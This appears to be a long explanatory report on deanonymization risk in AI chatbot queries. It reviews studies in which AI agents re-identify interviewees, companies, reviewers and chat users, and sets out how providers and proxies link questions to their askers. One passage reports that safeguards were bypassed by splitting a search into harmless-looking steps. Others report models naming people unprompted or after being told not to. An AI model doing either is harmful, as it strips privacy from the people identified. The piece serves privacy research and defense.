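A test on movie fans better shows what happens when a text contains only a few details. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 people who had posted both in Reddit's main movie forum and in smaller ones, and treated the two sets of posts as if they came from different people. The system could use only the films they mentioned and their opinions about them. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

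The lawyer's question has four identifying details, near the bottom of that range, but they are more useful for identification. Thousands of people may have an opinion about the same popular film, whereas only about one in 20 listed companies changed its finance chief in the quarter, under the shares assumed earlier. Announcements also state such facts outright, so a model doesn't have to guess whether two opinions came from the same person.

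Every person in these tests had a match waiting in the pool. A pile of chatbot questions is different, because many hypotheticals really are invented and others concern people with no public profile. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)A)

Here π is the share of texts that have a true match in the pool. Of those texts, T is the share the attacker matches correctly and F is the share it matches to the wrong candidate. The false-alarm rate, A, is the share of texts with no true match for which the attacker still names someone.

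Suppose an attacker has T = 50%, F = 5% and A = 5%. If every text has a match, 91% of the attacker's answers are right. If only one text in ten has a match, 50% are right, even though the attacker is equally skilled.

An attacker can compensate by answering only when very sure. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system could still find about 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision if only one text in 10,000 had a match. That estimate deserves little weight because it requires a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, and the researchers had only 5,000 unmatched profiles to measure the rate with. Even if none of those profiles had set off a false alarm, the true rate could be hundreds of times higher than one in a million.

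Someone who searches a whole log of queries for names will probably collect many wrong ones, unless they set a strict threshold and miss most of the right ones. A reader with a single query and good reason to think it is real has a much easier task.

### Interviews with the names removed

Professionals' own descriptions of their work resemble hypotheticals more closely than forum posts do. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked people how they used AI at work. The company had redacted some identifying details. The interviewees included 125 scientists.

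Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 scientists who seemed to be describing published work and had a model with web search look for the publications. Li checked the best matches by hand and accepted six. An attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The models' safeguards did not prevent this, because Li divided the job into steps that each looked harmless.

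A match to a publication does not always identify the interviewee, because most papers have several authors. Some of the six matches were theses, though, which have only one. Li rejected a seventh match because the paper appeared to still be under review, but noted that its publication would make identification more likely. The query from the device maker's lawyer would likewise become easier to identify if the company later announced that its plant falsified records.

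Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the same scientists and judged that it had correctly named nine. For two others, it named people whose public profiles contradicted the interview, and it gave no name for the remaining 22. The researchers could not be certain of the nine names, since nobody outside Anthropic has the answers. Nine is about 7% of all 125 scientists.

Anthropic told Li that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard", so the interviews are not a test of careful anonymization. The scientists also revealed much more than they would by asking a chatbot about one odd result, because the interviewer began by asking each of them to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output.

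#### Known answers

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) avoids the problem of missing answers by using invented interviews based on people whose identities were known. These people had identified themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions about their lives and work. A model drew facts from web pages that each person had linked to and wrote an interview about AI at work that included some of those facts. The researchers then removed names and other direct identifiers. People recruited to tell the invented interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

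The resulting set contained 822 interviews whose subjects' identities the researchers knew. They tested 15 configurations of AI models and blocked search results from the Reddit forum itself. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of the five used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, open-weight models that anyone can download and run, so a provider's safeguards cannot stop someone who runs them privately.

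Those percentages are somewhat generous, because a system could list several candidates and score a success if any of them was right. But the systems' confidence ratings were a good guide to which names were correct. When Wen and Li kept only the names that a system had marked as high confidence, precision for the six strongest systems rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. Someone who didn't know the right answers could therefore use the ratings to decide which results to act on.

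Three open-weight models identified the person in 15% to 28% of the interviews without web search, using only their training. The rest depended mostly on search, and the hard part was finding the right page. When the search results included the person's name, the systems identified them 91.2% of the time, but even the best system found the name for only 53.3% of the interviews.

Success also depended heavily on the person's occupation. Averaged over all configurations, the systems named 51% of professors with high confidence but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li attribute this to the public record, in which a professor's university, field and publications together often point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast. By that reasoning, a listed company should be easy to identify and an ordinary patient very hard.

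#### Forty-eight percent or three percent

Wen and Li also searched for the people in all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and ended up with 43 matches (3.4%), about one-fourteenth of the rate on their invented interviews.

Much of the difference comes from who the subjects were. The subjects of the invented interviews had all publicized their identity and had web pages that a search engine could find. They included 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers and 101 founders or chief executives. Most of Anthropic's interviewees came from the general workforce, and many may have no public page describing what they do. The model that wrote the invented interviews was also told to include as many of the person's attributes as would fit naturally.

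The two figures also measure different things. Wen and Li had no answers to check the real interviews against, so they accepted a match only if repeated runs produced the same person. Their first pass named 61 people with high confidence, but some of these matches were not reproduced in later runs. The repeat test may have rejected some correct matches and accepted some wrong ones. They also relied mainly on a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, for the real interviews, so the strongest systems might have found more.

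Length probably explains little of the gap between the real and invented interviews, since the invented ones imitated the format of the real ones. But both are much longer than a hypothetical question. Each invented interviewee gave eight answers totaling roughly 800 words, more than 20 times the length of the lawyer's question. Yet nearly half of the personal details appeared in the first answer, which averaged 130 words. A doctor's account of a difficult case could easily be that long, though Wen and Li did not test the first answers alone.

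For a professional's question, 3.4% is the better estimate when the subject is a private person, and 48% when the subject has a detailed public record. Both are probably too high for a question of a few lines, because the interviews are longer, but they could be too low if the reader knows who sent the question.

#### Masking and false details

Hiding names, places and similar details does not always prevent identification. Wen and Li ran a standard masking tool on 143 of the interviews in which at least one of 12 systems had identified the person. After masking, at least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of them.

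The 85.3% figure comes from a sample selected for being identifiable, so it does not show how often masking fails on texts in general. The researchers had already removed the direct identifiers, so the tool had little left to hide and altered only 0.42% of the characters. Most of the clues were ordinary phrases, such as a description of a role combined with a project and a length of time. The same kind of tool would leave "replaced its finance chief" unchanged.

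Other treatments worked better, as the average success rate of the 12 systems shows:

| Treatment of the 143 interviews | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Names and similar items masked | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Revealing phrases removed | 35.1% |
| True details replaced by false ones | 34.2% |

False details worked slightly better, protecting 44 of the 143 interviews from every system, but they can also lead to wrong answers for someone seeking advice. Several systems detected the contradictions, attributed them to transcript errors, and kept the right name. Changing only the device maker's location might therefore not prevent a model from finding the right name.

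Wen and Li also instructed the systems not to identify anyone, which cut the average to 21.6%. An observer who wants the name would not give that instruction. Of the answers that withheld a name, 37% came after a search that had already found it, and 58% still described the person's distinguishing details. A provider that relies on such an instruction would need to check the search records as well as the answers.

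A model may also identify somebody without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one of them anonymized, with exactly one person in both. Some requests were for ordinary analysis, such as checking whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the shared person across the tables in 70% to 80% of these cases, while GPT-5 did so in at most 25%. An instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude's average from 77% to 7% and made its analysis only slightly worse.

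Each table had only ten rows, and the researchers had planted a match, so this experiment is better evidence of what models will do unprompted than of how well they can search. It is still relevant to stored questions, because a provider's analyst who asks a model to sort customers' questions by topic could receive a name without wanting one if the model also has access to other records.

### Companies behind masked text

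Finance researchers have tested models' ability to identify companies because it can distort tests of whether models can predict share prices from old news. A model that recognizes a company may have memorized what happened next, so researchers usually hide the company's name. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) concluded in *The Memorization Problem* that hiding the name fails because models can reconstruct names and dates from very little context.

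Three other teams measured how often models recognize the company a text describes. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (Greve and Sablica, 2025) used single passages from such calls. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) used short news items.

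| Test | Text | Companies | Company identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Whole calls, with names, numbers and dates masked | Members of an index of about 3,000 | 66.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | The same calls, masked and reworded by a model | Same | 9.0% |
| Greve and Sablica | Passages without company or executive names | 35 in the information sector | 88.8% and 93.4% |
| Dehkordi and colleagues | News with names, dates and price moves masked | Choice of four, from the S&P 500 | 62% to 74% |

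Of the three tests, Wu and colleagues' has the most realistic pool of companies, not far short of the 4,000 listed companies assumed for the device maker. The calls in their main sample also took place after the model's training data ended, so the model could not recall the transcripts and had to recognize each company from the description of its business. But an average call ran to about 7,000 words (9,539 tokens, the word fragments that models process). Executives discuss products, customers and strategy at length in these calls, and a lawyer's question would contain a tiny fraction of that information.

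Wu and colleagues had a model mask each call and a model try to name the company. If the company was identified, the text went back for rewording and stronger masking, for up to three rounds. They measured the final rate of 9.0% with GPT-4o-mini, the same small 2024 model that had done the masking, so a stronger model would probably recognize more companies. The rewording also made the calls less useful, since a model predicted credit downgrades less well from the reworded calls than from the originals.

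Greve and Sablica's passages are much shorter, and their success rates are the highest. One passage, from the chipmaker AMD, didn't name the company but mentioned a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York, which was enough for many models to identify it. However, Greve and Sablica tested only the passages whose product and organization names they could swap with another company's, about 4% of the total. The swap reduced the success rates to 56.4% and 60.2%. A lawyer writing a hypothetical would leave product names out. The calls also date from 2018, so the models may have seen them in training.

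Dehkordi and colleagues ran the test closest to the device maker's question. Each text described one company's recent news without naming it, and the model had to choose among four companies of similar size in the same sector. Guesses based only on how much news each company usually attracts would be right 28% of the time, so accuracy of 62% to 74% is a large improvement. The open-weight model Laya was right only 32% of the time.

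Choosing from four options is much easier than choosing from 4,000, but it resembles the last step of the search for the device maker, when its size, industry and new finance chief have narrowed the field to two or three companies. The news items were public, and the commercial models came out more than a year after the period the items covered, so the models may have been trained on them. The lawyer's most sensitive fact, the falsified records, has not yet appeared in any news story, so a model could use only the background details that were already public.

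None of the three teams describes giving its models web search, which a real reader would have. Search improved the results for every model that Wen and Li tested both with and without it. For a listed company described by several checkable facts, the tests therefore probably understate the risk in this respect, although their longer texts and smaller pools make them overstate it in others.

### Court rulings and medical records

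Of the texts researchers have tested, anonymized court rulings look most like a lawyer's hypothetical. Both describe a real dispute in legal terms, with the parties' names taken out. In *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus tried to re-identify people in decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and, for comparison, in Wikipedia pages from which they had removed the names.

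The models often identified the people on Wikipedia, but even the best struggled with the court decisions. Models did better when they were larger and when the texts were longer. The researchers concluded that the risk was minimal in the vast majority of cases "for now". The difference between the two kinds of text fits Wen and Li's results on occupations, since everyone with a Wikipedia page has a public record and most parties to a lawsuit do not.

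This is the strongest evidence that a stranger may be unable to identify an ordinary client from a hypothetical, but it is three years old. On the 143 interviews that Wen and Li selected, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42.0% of the people using search, before any extra masking. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting. Neither Wen and Li nor Lermen and colleagues tested models on court rulings. A case that newspapers covered would be much easier to identify than a typical one, because an agent could find the reports.

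The evidence on medical records is more about inferring sensitive facts than identifying people. Lermen and colleagues describe a study by Xin and colleagues of medical records and chatbot conversations from which commercial software had removed personal details. Someone with auxiliary information could still infer sensitive attributes from the remaining text, which is the attribute disclosure introduced earlier. A relative who recognizes a patient in a doctor's question could learn the diagnosis in the same way, but a stranger would still have to find out who the patient is.

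### Real chatbot conversations

Ko and colleagues came closest to testing real questions to an AI. They had a model pick 30 privacy-relevant sessions from 1,916 that their own research group had held with ChatGPT, leaving out those that were mostly programming or grammar correction. They masked names, email addresses and file paths, and gave all 30 sessions to an agent with web search.

The agent correctly named one person. It used place and employer to find a broad group, then narrowed the group by the person's role and research topic. References to publications left a few candidates, and the dates of events mentioned in the chats identified the person. The researchers could confirm the name because at most 12 people could have written the conversations. For most of the other conversations, the agent could only partly narrow down who the writer was.

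The researchers had more success with longer records. They chose 40 of the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. Each contained more than 200 queries and repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. They excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names. The agent produced ten identities that the researchers could corroborate from public sources. Because the 40 histories were among the most revealing of about 1.6 million, this result is weak evidence of how often the agent could identify a typical user.

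In both experiments, the agent identified the person typing, not a client or patient they were asking about. Professionals who remove a client's details from a question often leave in their own, such as their specialty, city and the kind of institution they work for.

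## What knowing the asker adds

So far, the person reading the device maker's question has mostly not known who sent it and has had to consider all 4,000 listed companies. Someone who knows which lawyer sent it can start with that lawyer's clients.

Suppose the lawyer leaves out the new finance chief, so a stranger is left with 20 candidates. Suppose also that the lawyer's firm acts for three listed device makers, as shown in court dockets, deal announcements and the firm's website. If the question is about one of those clients, a reader who knows the firm has at most three candidates, even before considering size or sterilization.

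This table gives each reader's chance of picking the right company, calculated from the invented shares and the formula for κ given earlier, assuming the firm's clients are typical device makers.

| Details in the question | Stranger | Reader who knows the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Makes medical devices | 0.8% | 33% |
| Also mid-sized | 2.5% | 70% |
| Also sterilizes at an outside plant | 5% | 84% |
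| Also changed finance chief this quarter | 63% | 99% |

Deleting the mention of the finance chief cuts the stranger's chance from 63% to 5%, but the chance for the reader who knows the firm falls only from 99% to 84%. The lawyer could go further and write "a listed company" without naming the industry. If the firm acts for 40 listed companies, the reader who knows the firm would then have 40 candidates, as many as a stranger has after learning both the industry and the size. In that case, knowing the firm provides log₂(4,000/40), or 6.6 bits, of information, more than any single detail in the question.

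The client list can also mislead. Firms do not name every client publicly, and a company with an embarrassing problem may hire a new firm for it. The lawyer might instead represent the sterilization plant, an investor or a whistleblower. A reader who trusts the list would then blame a company that has nothing to do with the question.

An in-house lawyer has one client, so k is 1 whatever the lawyer removes from the question, which is why Opinion 511R singles out in-house counsel. Disguising the question can hide only the confidential fact, and even the shortened question about a supplier's misconduct hints at that fact. The employer's best protection is doubt about whether the question concerns a real event, since lawyers also ask such questions to write policies or prepare training. A scientist who asks about an odd result from their own laboratory is in a similar position, because the confidential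 fact is the asker's own.

A doctor's name narrows the possibilities just as sharply. Singling out one American takes about 28 bits of information, and knowing that the person is one of a family doctor's 2,000 patients supplies 17 of them. Sex, age and a condition that affects one person in 200 would supply roughly 15 more. A stranger cannot use the doctor's name this way because patient lists are secret, but a receptionist or an insurer could, and so could a neighbor who knows which clinic someone attends.

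Some doctors ask colleagues for advice in public, under their own accounts. Boyland, Cortes-Penfield and Marcelin (2022), in *Curbsiding Twitter*, collected six weeks of posts with a hashtag that infectious-disease clinicians use. They found 108 such requests, of which 91 described a clinical scenario. Readers of these posts can look up the account's owner as well as read the case.

### What a provider holds

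A provider usually knows who is asking without having to infer it. Under its *US privacy policy*, updated in September 2026, OpenAI collects a consumer user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information. It also receives the network (IP) address, device identifiers and time of each request, along with any files users upload, data from services they connect, and "memories", facts that ChatGPT keeps from earlier chats.

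Any of these can reveal the names a lawyer left out of a question. A question that omits the device maker's name may sit in the same account as a draft letter that includes it. If the user connects their phone's contacts, OpenAI uploads information from the address book to see who else uses its services, and a lawyer's contacts can be close to a client list.

Providers have also begun to check identities. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require verification for access to certain products or models. An organization may have to give its legal name, address and registration number, and a person may have to show a government ID and take a selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for some users. An outside firm, Persona, keeps the ID and the selfie, and Anthropic can look at the records when it needs to, for example to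 review an appeal. Anthropic promises to use them only to confirm who the user is and to meet its legal and safety obligations.

The three main kinds of account differ in how the asker appears to the provider:

| Account | What shows who asked | Use of the text for training |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Personal name, email address, payment details, network address, device | OpenAI may train on it unless the user opts out; Anthropic may if the user allows it |
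| Business | The employer's contract and each employee's login | Not by default at OpenAI |
| Programming interface (API) | The account of the company whose software sends the question, sometimes with a code for each user | Not by default at OpenAI |

A business account tends to identify the asker more reliably than a personal one. The employer's name is on the contract, and staff can sign in through the employer's system. If the asker is an in-house lawyer, the provider knows the client before the lawyer types anything. Professionals are often told to use business accounts, which do have better terms. For instance, OpenAI lets customers of its largest plans decide how long it keeps their data. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* separates consumer plans from its Team, Enterprise and developer products, which have their own agreements.

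Administrators of business accounts may also be able to read employees' chats. If someone registers a personal account with a work email address, OpenAI may tell the employer that the account exists.

When queries arrive through the programming interface, a provider may see only the company that built the software, such as the maker of a legal research tool. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that this company attach a stable code for each end user. It suggests *hashing* a username or email address, which scrambles it in a fixed way so that the same address always gives the same code. OpenAI can then link one lawyer's questions to each other without receiving a name. But anyone with a list of lawyers' email addresses can hash each one and look for a match, unless the toolmaker added a secret value before hashing. The toolmaker usually knows both the lawyer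 and the question.

A provider can hold this information without using it to find a client. OpenAI promises not to re-identify information that it has de-identified, unless the law requires it to. That promise doesn't cover a hypothetical stored under the lawyer's own name, because the record as a whole still names the lawyer.

### Two cases where the text hardly mattered

Account data can reveal confidential facts even when nobody reads a question. In 2013 Goldman Sachs complained to Bloomberg, whose terminals supply banks with market data and news. According to Quartz's *What Bloomberg employees can see when they snoop on customers*, the company's staff could see when any customer had last logged in, and a Bloomberg reporter had used this to guess that a Goldman partner had left the firm. Carrier Management (2013) reported a similar case at JPMorgan, citing a source with direct knowledge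 of the discussions. The "London Whale", a trader whose team lost more than $6 billion, had not logged in for several days, so Bloomberg reporters called repeatedly to ask whether he had left. JPMorgan did not formally complain, and Bloomberg had no record of a complaint.

Network addresses revealed larger secrets in a study of EDGAR, the US database of company filings. *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner* (2022) matched the database's search records to the network addresses of investment firms. It examined activist investors, who buy into a company to press for changes and must announce a large stake in a notice called a 13D. Certain investors persistently downloaded documents about a particular activist's targets in the days before the activist announced a stake, and they bought the shares before the price jumped. The study's title describes the activists' plans as strategically leaked.

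These investors downloaded only public material. The researchers used who had looked at which company, and when, to infer that an investor seemed to know about an unannounced campaign. A question that contains no confidential fact can likewise reveal one to a reader who knows the asker. If a law firm known for hostile takeovers starts asking about one state's takeover statute, a reader with the firm's client list can guess at a bid.

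### Questions sent through a proxy

One response is to hide the asker with an *anonymizing proxy*, a service that relays questions and answers between customer and provider without passing on the customer's name, network address or other account data. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a VPN, which hides an internet user's address from the sites they visit. Customers buy credits to use the proxy, sometimes anonymously.

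The provider still receives the full text, and the customer has to trust the proxy, which sees both who is asking and what they ask. Other methods also hide the text, but computing on encrypted text takes too much processing power for normal use, and secure hardware works only with certain models or providers.

Because a proxy passes on the text of a query, the provider may recognize its author. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, define *authorship attribution* as finding the most likely author of a text among a set of candidates. *Profiling* instead infers traits such as the author's age, and *verification* decides whether one given person wrote the text. A provider's registered users are an obvious set of candidates, and the provider also has the chats they sent before they switched to a proxy.

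Pham and colleagues built a test of this situation, PromptAnonBench, from more than 175,000 real conversations. Most came from WildChat, a collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and about 4,000 came from SWE-Chat, in which programmers worked with AI coding agents. The researchers kept only what users typed and sorted the conversations by date. They treated the most recent quarter as anonymous and gave the attacker the earlier ones with the users' identities attached.

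The simplest attack turns each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then attributes an anonymous conversation to whoever wrote the earlier conversation with the closest embedding. If the match is too weak, the attack makes no attribution, since the writer may be someone the provider has never seen.

| | Coding users | WildChat users |
|---|---|---|
| Known users to be found | About 30 | About 500 to 1,500 |
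| Median words typed per conversation | 58 | 45 |
| Known users linked at least once | 50–75% | Up to about 10% |
| Random guessing | At most 5% | At most 1% |

The conversations are short. WildChat's median is 45 words, close to the 37 words of the lawyer's question. Lermen and colleagues, and Wen and Li, identified people who had supplied far more text.

The linking rates are hard to interpret because a user who sends more questions gives the attacker more chances. Pham and colleagues counted a known user as found if the attack correctly linked *at least one* of that user's anonymous conversations. If each question had an independent 5% chance of identifying its author, someone who sent 20 would have a 64% chance of being identified.

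These results also depend on the *false acceptance rate*, which the researchers held to 10%. It is the share of outsiders, people with no earlier history at the provider, for whom the attack wrongly matched at least one conversation to a known user. Suppose 1,000 known users and 1,000 outsiders send questions through a proxy. For WildChat-like users, the attack would correctly link about 100 known users and wrongly link about 100 outsiders. It would also link some known users to the wrong person, so at most half of the people it linked would be linked correctly. With nine outsiders for every known user, that share would be at most one in ten.

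For the coding users, the same calculation with equal numbers gives up to 83–88% correct, which is good enough to act on. But there were only about 30 users, so each one counts for more than three percentage points and the range of 50–75% is rough. The coding users were probably easier to link because they had more conversations each (27 on average, against seven) and because there were only 146 of them in the whole dataset, against 25,357 in WildChat. They may also have kept returning to the same project, although the researchers had removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and repository names.

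It is unclear whether professionals more closely resemble the programmers or WildChat's users. A lawyer who works for one device maker and asks about sterilization every week is probably more like the programmers, while a general practitioner who asks about a different illness each time is probably more like WildChat's users. Pham and colleagues defined a WildChat user by combining a scrambled network address with the browser's type and language settings, so two coworkers in one office with identical browsers could count as one person. Merging coworkers in this way would make little difference to the risk for a law firm's client, because someone reading the queries needs to know only which firm sent them.

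#### Old chats and rewritten questions

Linking became harder as the identified chats got older, though it still worked much better than guessing. The researchers attribute the decline partly to changes in people's topics and writing style, and partly to changes in the mix of known users and outsiders. A longer history did not reliably help the attacker, since it also brought in more candidates. A lawyer who switches to a proxy therefore gains some protection over time, but the attack linked one pair of WildChat conversations that were five months apart, among more than 40,000 candidates.

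Pham and colleagues also tested whether rewriting the questions would protect users from the attack. StyleRemix pushed every text toward the same formal style. A tool from the proxy service OpenAnonymity used a language model to replace names, organizations, projects and places with placeholders and to remove quirks such as emojis and catchphrases. Neither tool substantially reduced the share of users the attack linked.

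They then tried a defense of their own, PromptEmbad, which adds a final message meant to make the embedding model treat the conversation as being about something else, such as beekeeping. This also failed to keep users from being linked to a name. It did make it harder to group anonymous conversations by author, but a provider could get around it by checking for such messages.

The most drastic method replaced words at random under a mathematical privacy limit. It left about 40–50% of the coding users exposed and made their conversations unintelligible. A language model graded a sample of the conversations and rated 53% unusable.

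A defense has to work on all of a person's conversations, because an attacker needs only one failure. Most of these defenses also don't alter the subject matter. OpenAnonymity instructs its model to preserve a question's intent and core technical constraints, so the device maker's question would come out nearly unchanged. It contains no names, and the lawyer has to mention that the company "sterilizes its products at an outside plant."

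### Recognizing a writer from one text

If a lawyer has never had an account, the provider has no old chats to compare, but the lawyer may have published something. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave AI models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. The texts included 15,136 anonymous reviews that researchers wrote for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote them had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

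The researchers then gave the model the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers and repeated the test on 2,000 reviews. Accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84%, and the model correctly attributed about nine in ten of the reviews whose writers were listed. The list serves the same purpose as a firm's client list in the device maker's case. It contains nothing confidential, but it limits the possible answers to the names on it.

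These reviewers were unusually easy to identify because they publish on the subjects they review. The model identified none of the reviewers it rated as unfamiliar, but it named the reviewer for 76% of reviews by those it rated most familiar. On Reddit, it identified the username behind 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum within a year, but only 2% of comments by people who had not posted there. The model also did better on longer texts, naming the writers of 14% of short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

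A 37-word question from a lawyer who rarely publishes is therefore probably safe from this method. A law professor with a long-running blog is at greater risk, particularly when pasting in a memo of several pages. Self-descriptions add to the risk. One academic reviewer's remark about being "primarily a wellbeing researcher" helped the model name that person, and lawyers and doctors often open a question with a similar line to get a better answer.

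Rewriting worked somewhat better here than in the proxy test. When another model paraphrased private reviews to hide their authors' style, the share that two models could attribute fell from about 41% to about 15%. For Reddit comments, the share that Claude Opus 5.5 could attribute fell less, from 16.8% to 10.4%.

The models seldom refused to name an author, and stored account information can also reveal who the author is. In an early run, the coding tool Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address when it attributed a text the account holder had written. Desai and colleagues switched to the programming interface for nearly all of their tests so that the models would not have this information.

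### From the asker to the subject

None of these experiments tried to find out whom a question was about. After linking an anonymous question to a lawyer, the reader still needs a list of the lawyer's clients to identify the subject. The subject must be on that list, and the question must concern a real matter. The question must also contain enough detail to choose among the clients, unless there is only one.

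Suppose a reader has a 50% chance of having the right lawyer, an 80% chance that the subject is on the firm's public list, and an 84% chance of picking the right device maker from that list. If these chances are independent, the reader has about a 34% chance of naming the company. These numbers are invented. A stranger with the same question and no idea who sent it had a 5% chance, so even an unreliable link to the asker can help more than another detail about the subject.

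A provider that works out which cardiologist asked a question usually still can't identify the patient, because it has no list of the cardiologist's patients. The provider could do so if the doctor had uploaded a list or named the patient elsewhere in the account. A hospital colleague who saw the same question might identify the patient from the ward records within a minute.

Someone who is suing the device maker and obtains a set of stored questions can take the steps in the opposite order and search the set for the company's lawyers first, because court filings name them.

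## What a series of questions reveals

People usually follow up a chatbot's answer with more facts and another question. Anyone who reads these questions and can tell that they came from the same person can combine the details in them. Researchers call it the *mosaic effect* when pieces of information that are harmless on their own together reveal a confidential fact.

Suppose the device maker's lawyer starts with the safest version of the question and adds other details only as the conversation calls for them. With the invented shares used earlier, the field narrows like this:

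| Message | Companies that still fit |
|---|---|
| When must a listed company disclose misconduct by a supplier? | 4,000 |
| Does it matter that the company is a mid-sized medical-device maker? | 40 |
| The supplier sterilizes its products. Must it recall them? | 20 |
| Can a finance chief who started this quarter sign the accounts? | 1 |

Together, the four messages narrow the possible companies as much as the single 37-word question did, because the shares of companies matching each detail multiply to the same number however the details are split. But no message looks dangerous on its own. The last one would fit 200 companies, so a lawyer who checks each message separately before sending it might approve all four.

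Very vague details add up too. If each of ten questions contains a detail that fits half of the remaining companies, the ten details together leave about four of the 4,000. One precise detail that fits one company in a thousand would narrow the list as much.

Real conversations probably narrow the list of possible companies more slowly than this, because follow-up questions often repeat earlier facts, which doesn't rule out any more companies. The reader also has to know that the questions concern one matter, which is usually obvious within a single thread but may not be across a whole account. If the lawyer asks about sterilization for one client and a new finance chief for another, a reader who combines the two will find either no company or the wrong one.

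But askers also give away details they never planned to include. If the chatbot assumes that the company owns the plant and the lawyer corrects it, the correction rules out every device maker with a plant of its own.

### Changing one fact and asking again

A lawyer often wants to know which facts matter, and the easiest way to find out is to change one and ask again. Suppose the lawyer asks whether the company must tell the market if the plant handles a tenth of its products, then asks again with a third instead of a tenth. Only that number changed, so someone who reads both questions learns that the lawyer is worried about the plant's share of production.

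The reader doesn't yet know which number is real, if either is, but the next questions may settle it. If the lawyer then asks how to word the announcement, the company probably has something to announce. Suppose the reader starts out thinking the two versions are equally likely, and each follow-up is four times as likely to fit the real version as the other. One follow-up then raises the reader's confidence in the real version to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. Facts that stay the same across questions are also informative. A lawyer who varies the plant's share, the dates and the number of products, but always writes about a device maker, probably represents one.

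Comparing two questions to find a secret is called *differencing*, and computer scientists worked out its theory for databases. In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, Denning and Schlorer (1983) give the example of an engineering department with one female professor. If the university publishes the total salary of the department's professors and the total for the men among them, anyone can subtract to find her salary.

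An obvious safeguard is to refuse any question about a very small group. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed how to get around it. Their example is an invented college database with 12 people in it, which refuses to report on fewer than two people or more than ten. The questioner knows that someone named Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor, and wants her salary. The database will not answer a question about one person, so the questioner asks about two larger groups:

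- All women: five people, who earn $90,000 in total.
- All women except computer science professors: four people, who earn $75,000 in total.

The two groups differ by one person, who earns $15,000. The question about the second group is a *tracker*, a permitted question that lets someone work out the answer to a forbidden one.

This tracker works only for Dodd, but Denning and colleagues also found *general trackers*, which work for anyone in the database. In the same college, "men" is one. The questioner asks for the total salary of everyone who is either a man or a female computer science professor ($119,000), and then of everyone who is either a woman or a female computer science professor ($90,000). Adding the two totals counts Dodd's salary twice and everyone else's once, so subtracting the college's total of $194,000 again leaves $15,000. The researchers concluded that limits strict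 enough to matter would make a database useless for statistics without making it secure.

Unlike a database attacker, who chooses the questions and gets exact numbers back, someone reading a log of a lawyer's questions has only the questions the lawyer asked. But the reader sees the full text of each question, which usually contains far more information than a total.

Denning and Schlorer distinguish memoryless safeguards, which judge each question separately, from *auditing*, which keeps a record of earlier questions and checks what the new one would reveal in combination with them. A lawyer who checks each message separately against comment 4 is using a memoryless safeguard. Auditing would mean rereading the whole thread, and any other chats about the client, before each message. Auditing can still fail, because a refusal may reveal information. If the lawyer answers every question the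 chatbot asks except the one about the plant's location, a reader can guess that the location would identify the plant.

#### Why vagueness wears out

Blurring the facts protects them less as the number of questions grows. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim gave the best-known proof in 2003. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a database that holds one yes-or-no secret about each person. The attacker already knows everything else about these people and can ask how many people in any group have a yes. The database adds an error to every answer.

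Suppose 100 people each have a confidential yes or no, and each answer can be off by up to five. The attacker asks how many people in every possible group have a yes, then picks any list of 100 guesses whose counts are within five of all the answers. At least 80 of the guesses must be right. If 21 were wrong, at least 11 would be wrong in the same direction, say people with a yes whom the attacker put down as a no. One question was about exactly 11 of these people. The true count is 11 and the list's count is zero, and no answer can be within five of both, so the attacker would have rejected the list.

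This attack needs 2¹⁰⁰ questions, so nobody could carry it out. In Dinur and Nissim's second attack, the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of people, and an ordinary computer can do the calculation. But it works only if the errors in the answers are much smaller than the square root of the number of people, which means well under 100 for 10,000 people. Cohen and colleagues report that some of them used such methods to extract data from Diffix, a commercial system built to prevent this.

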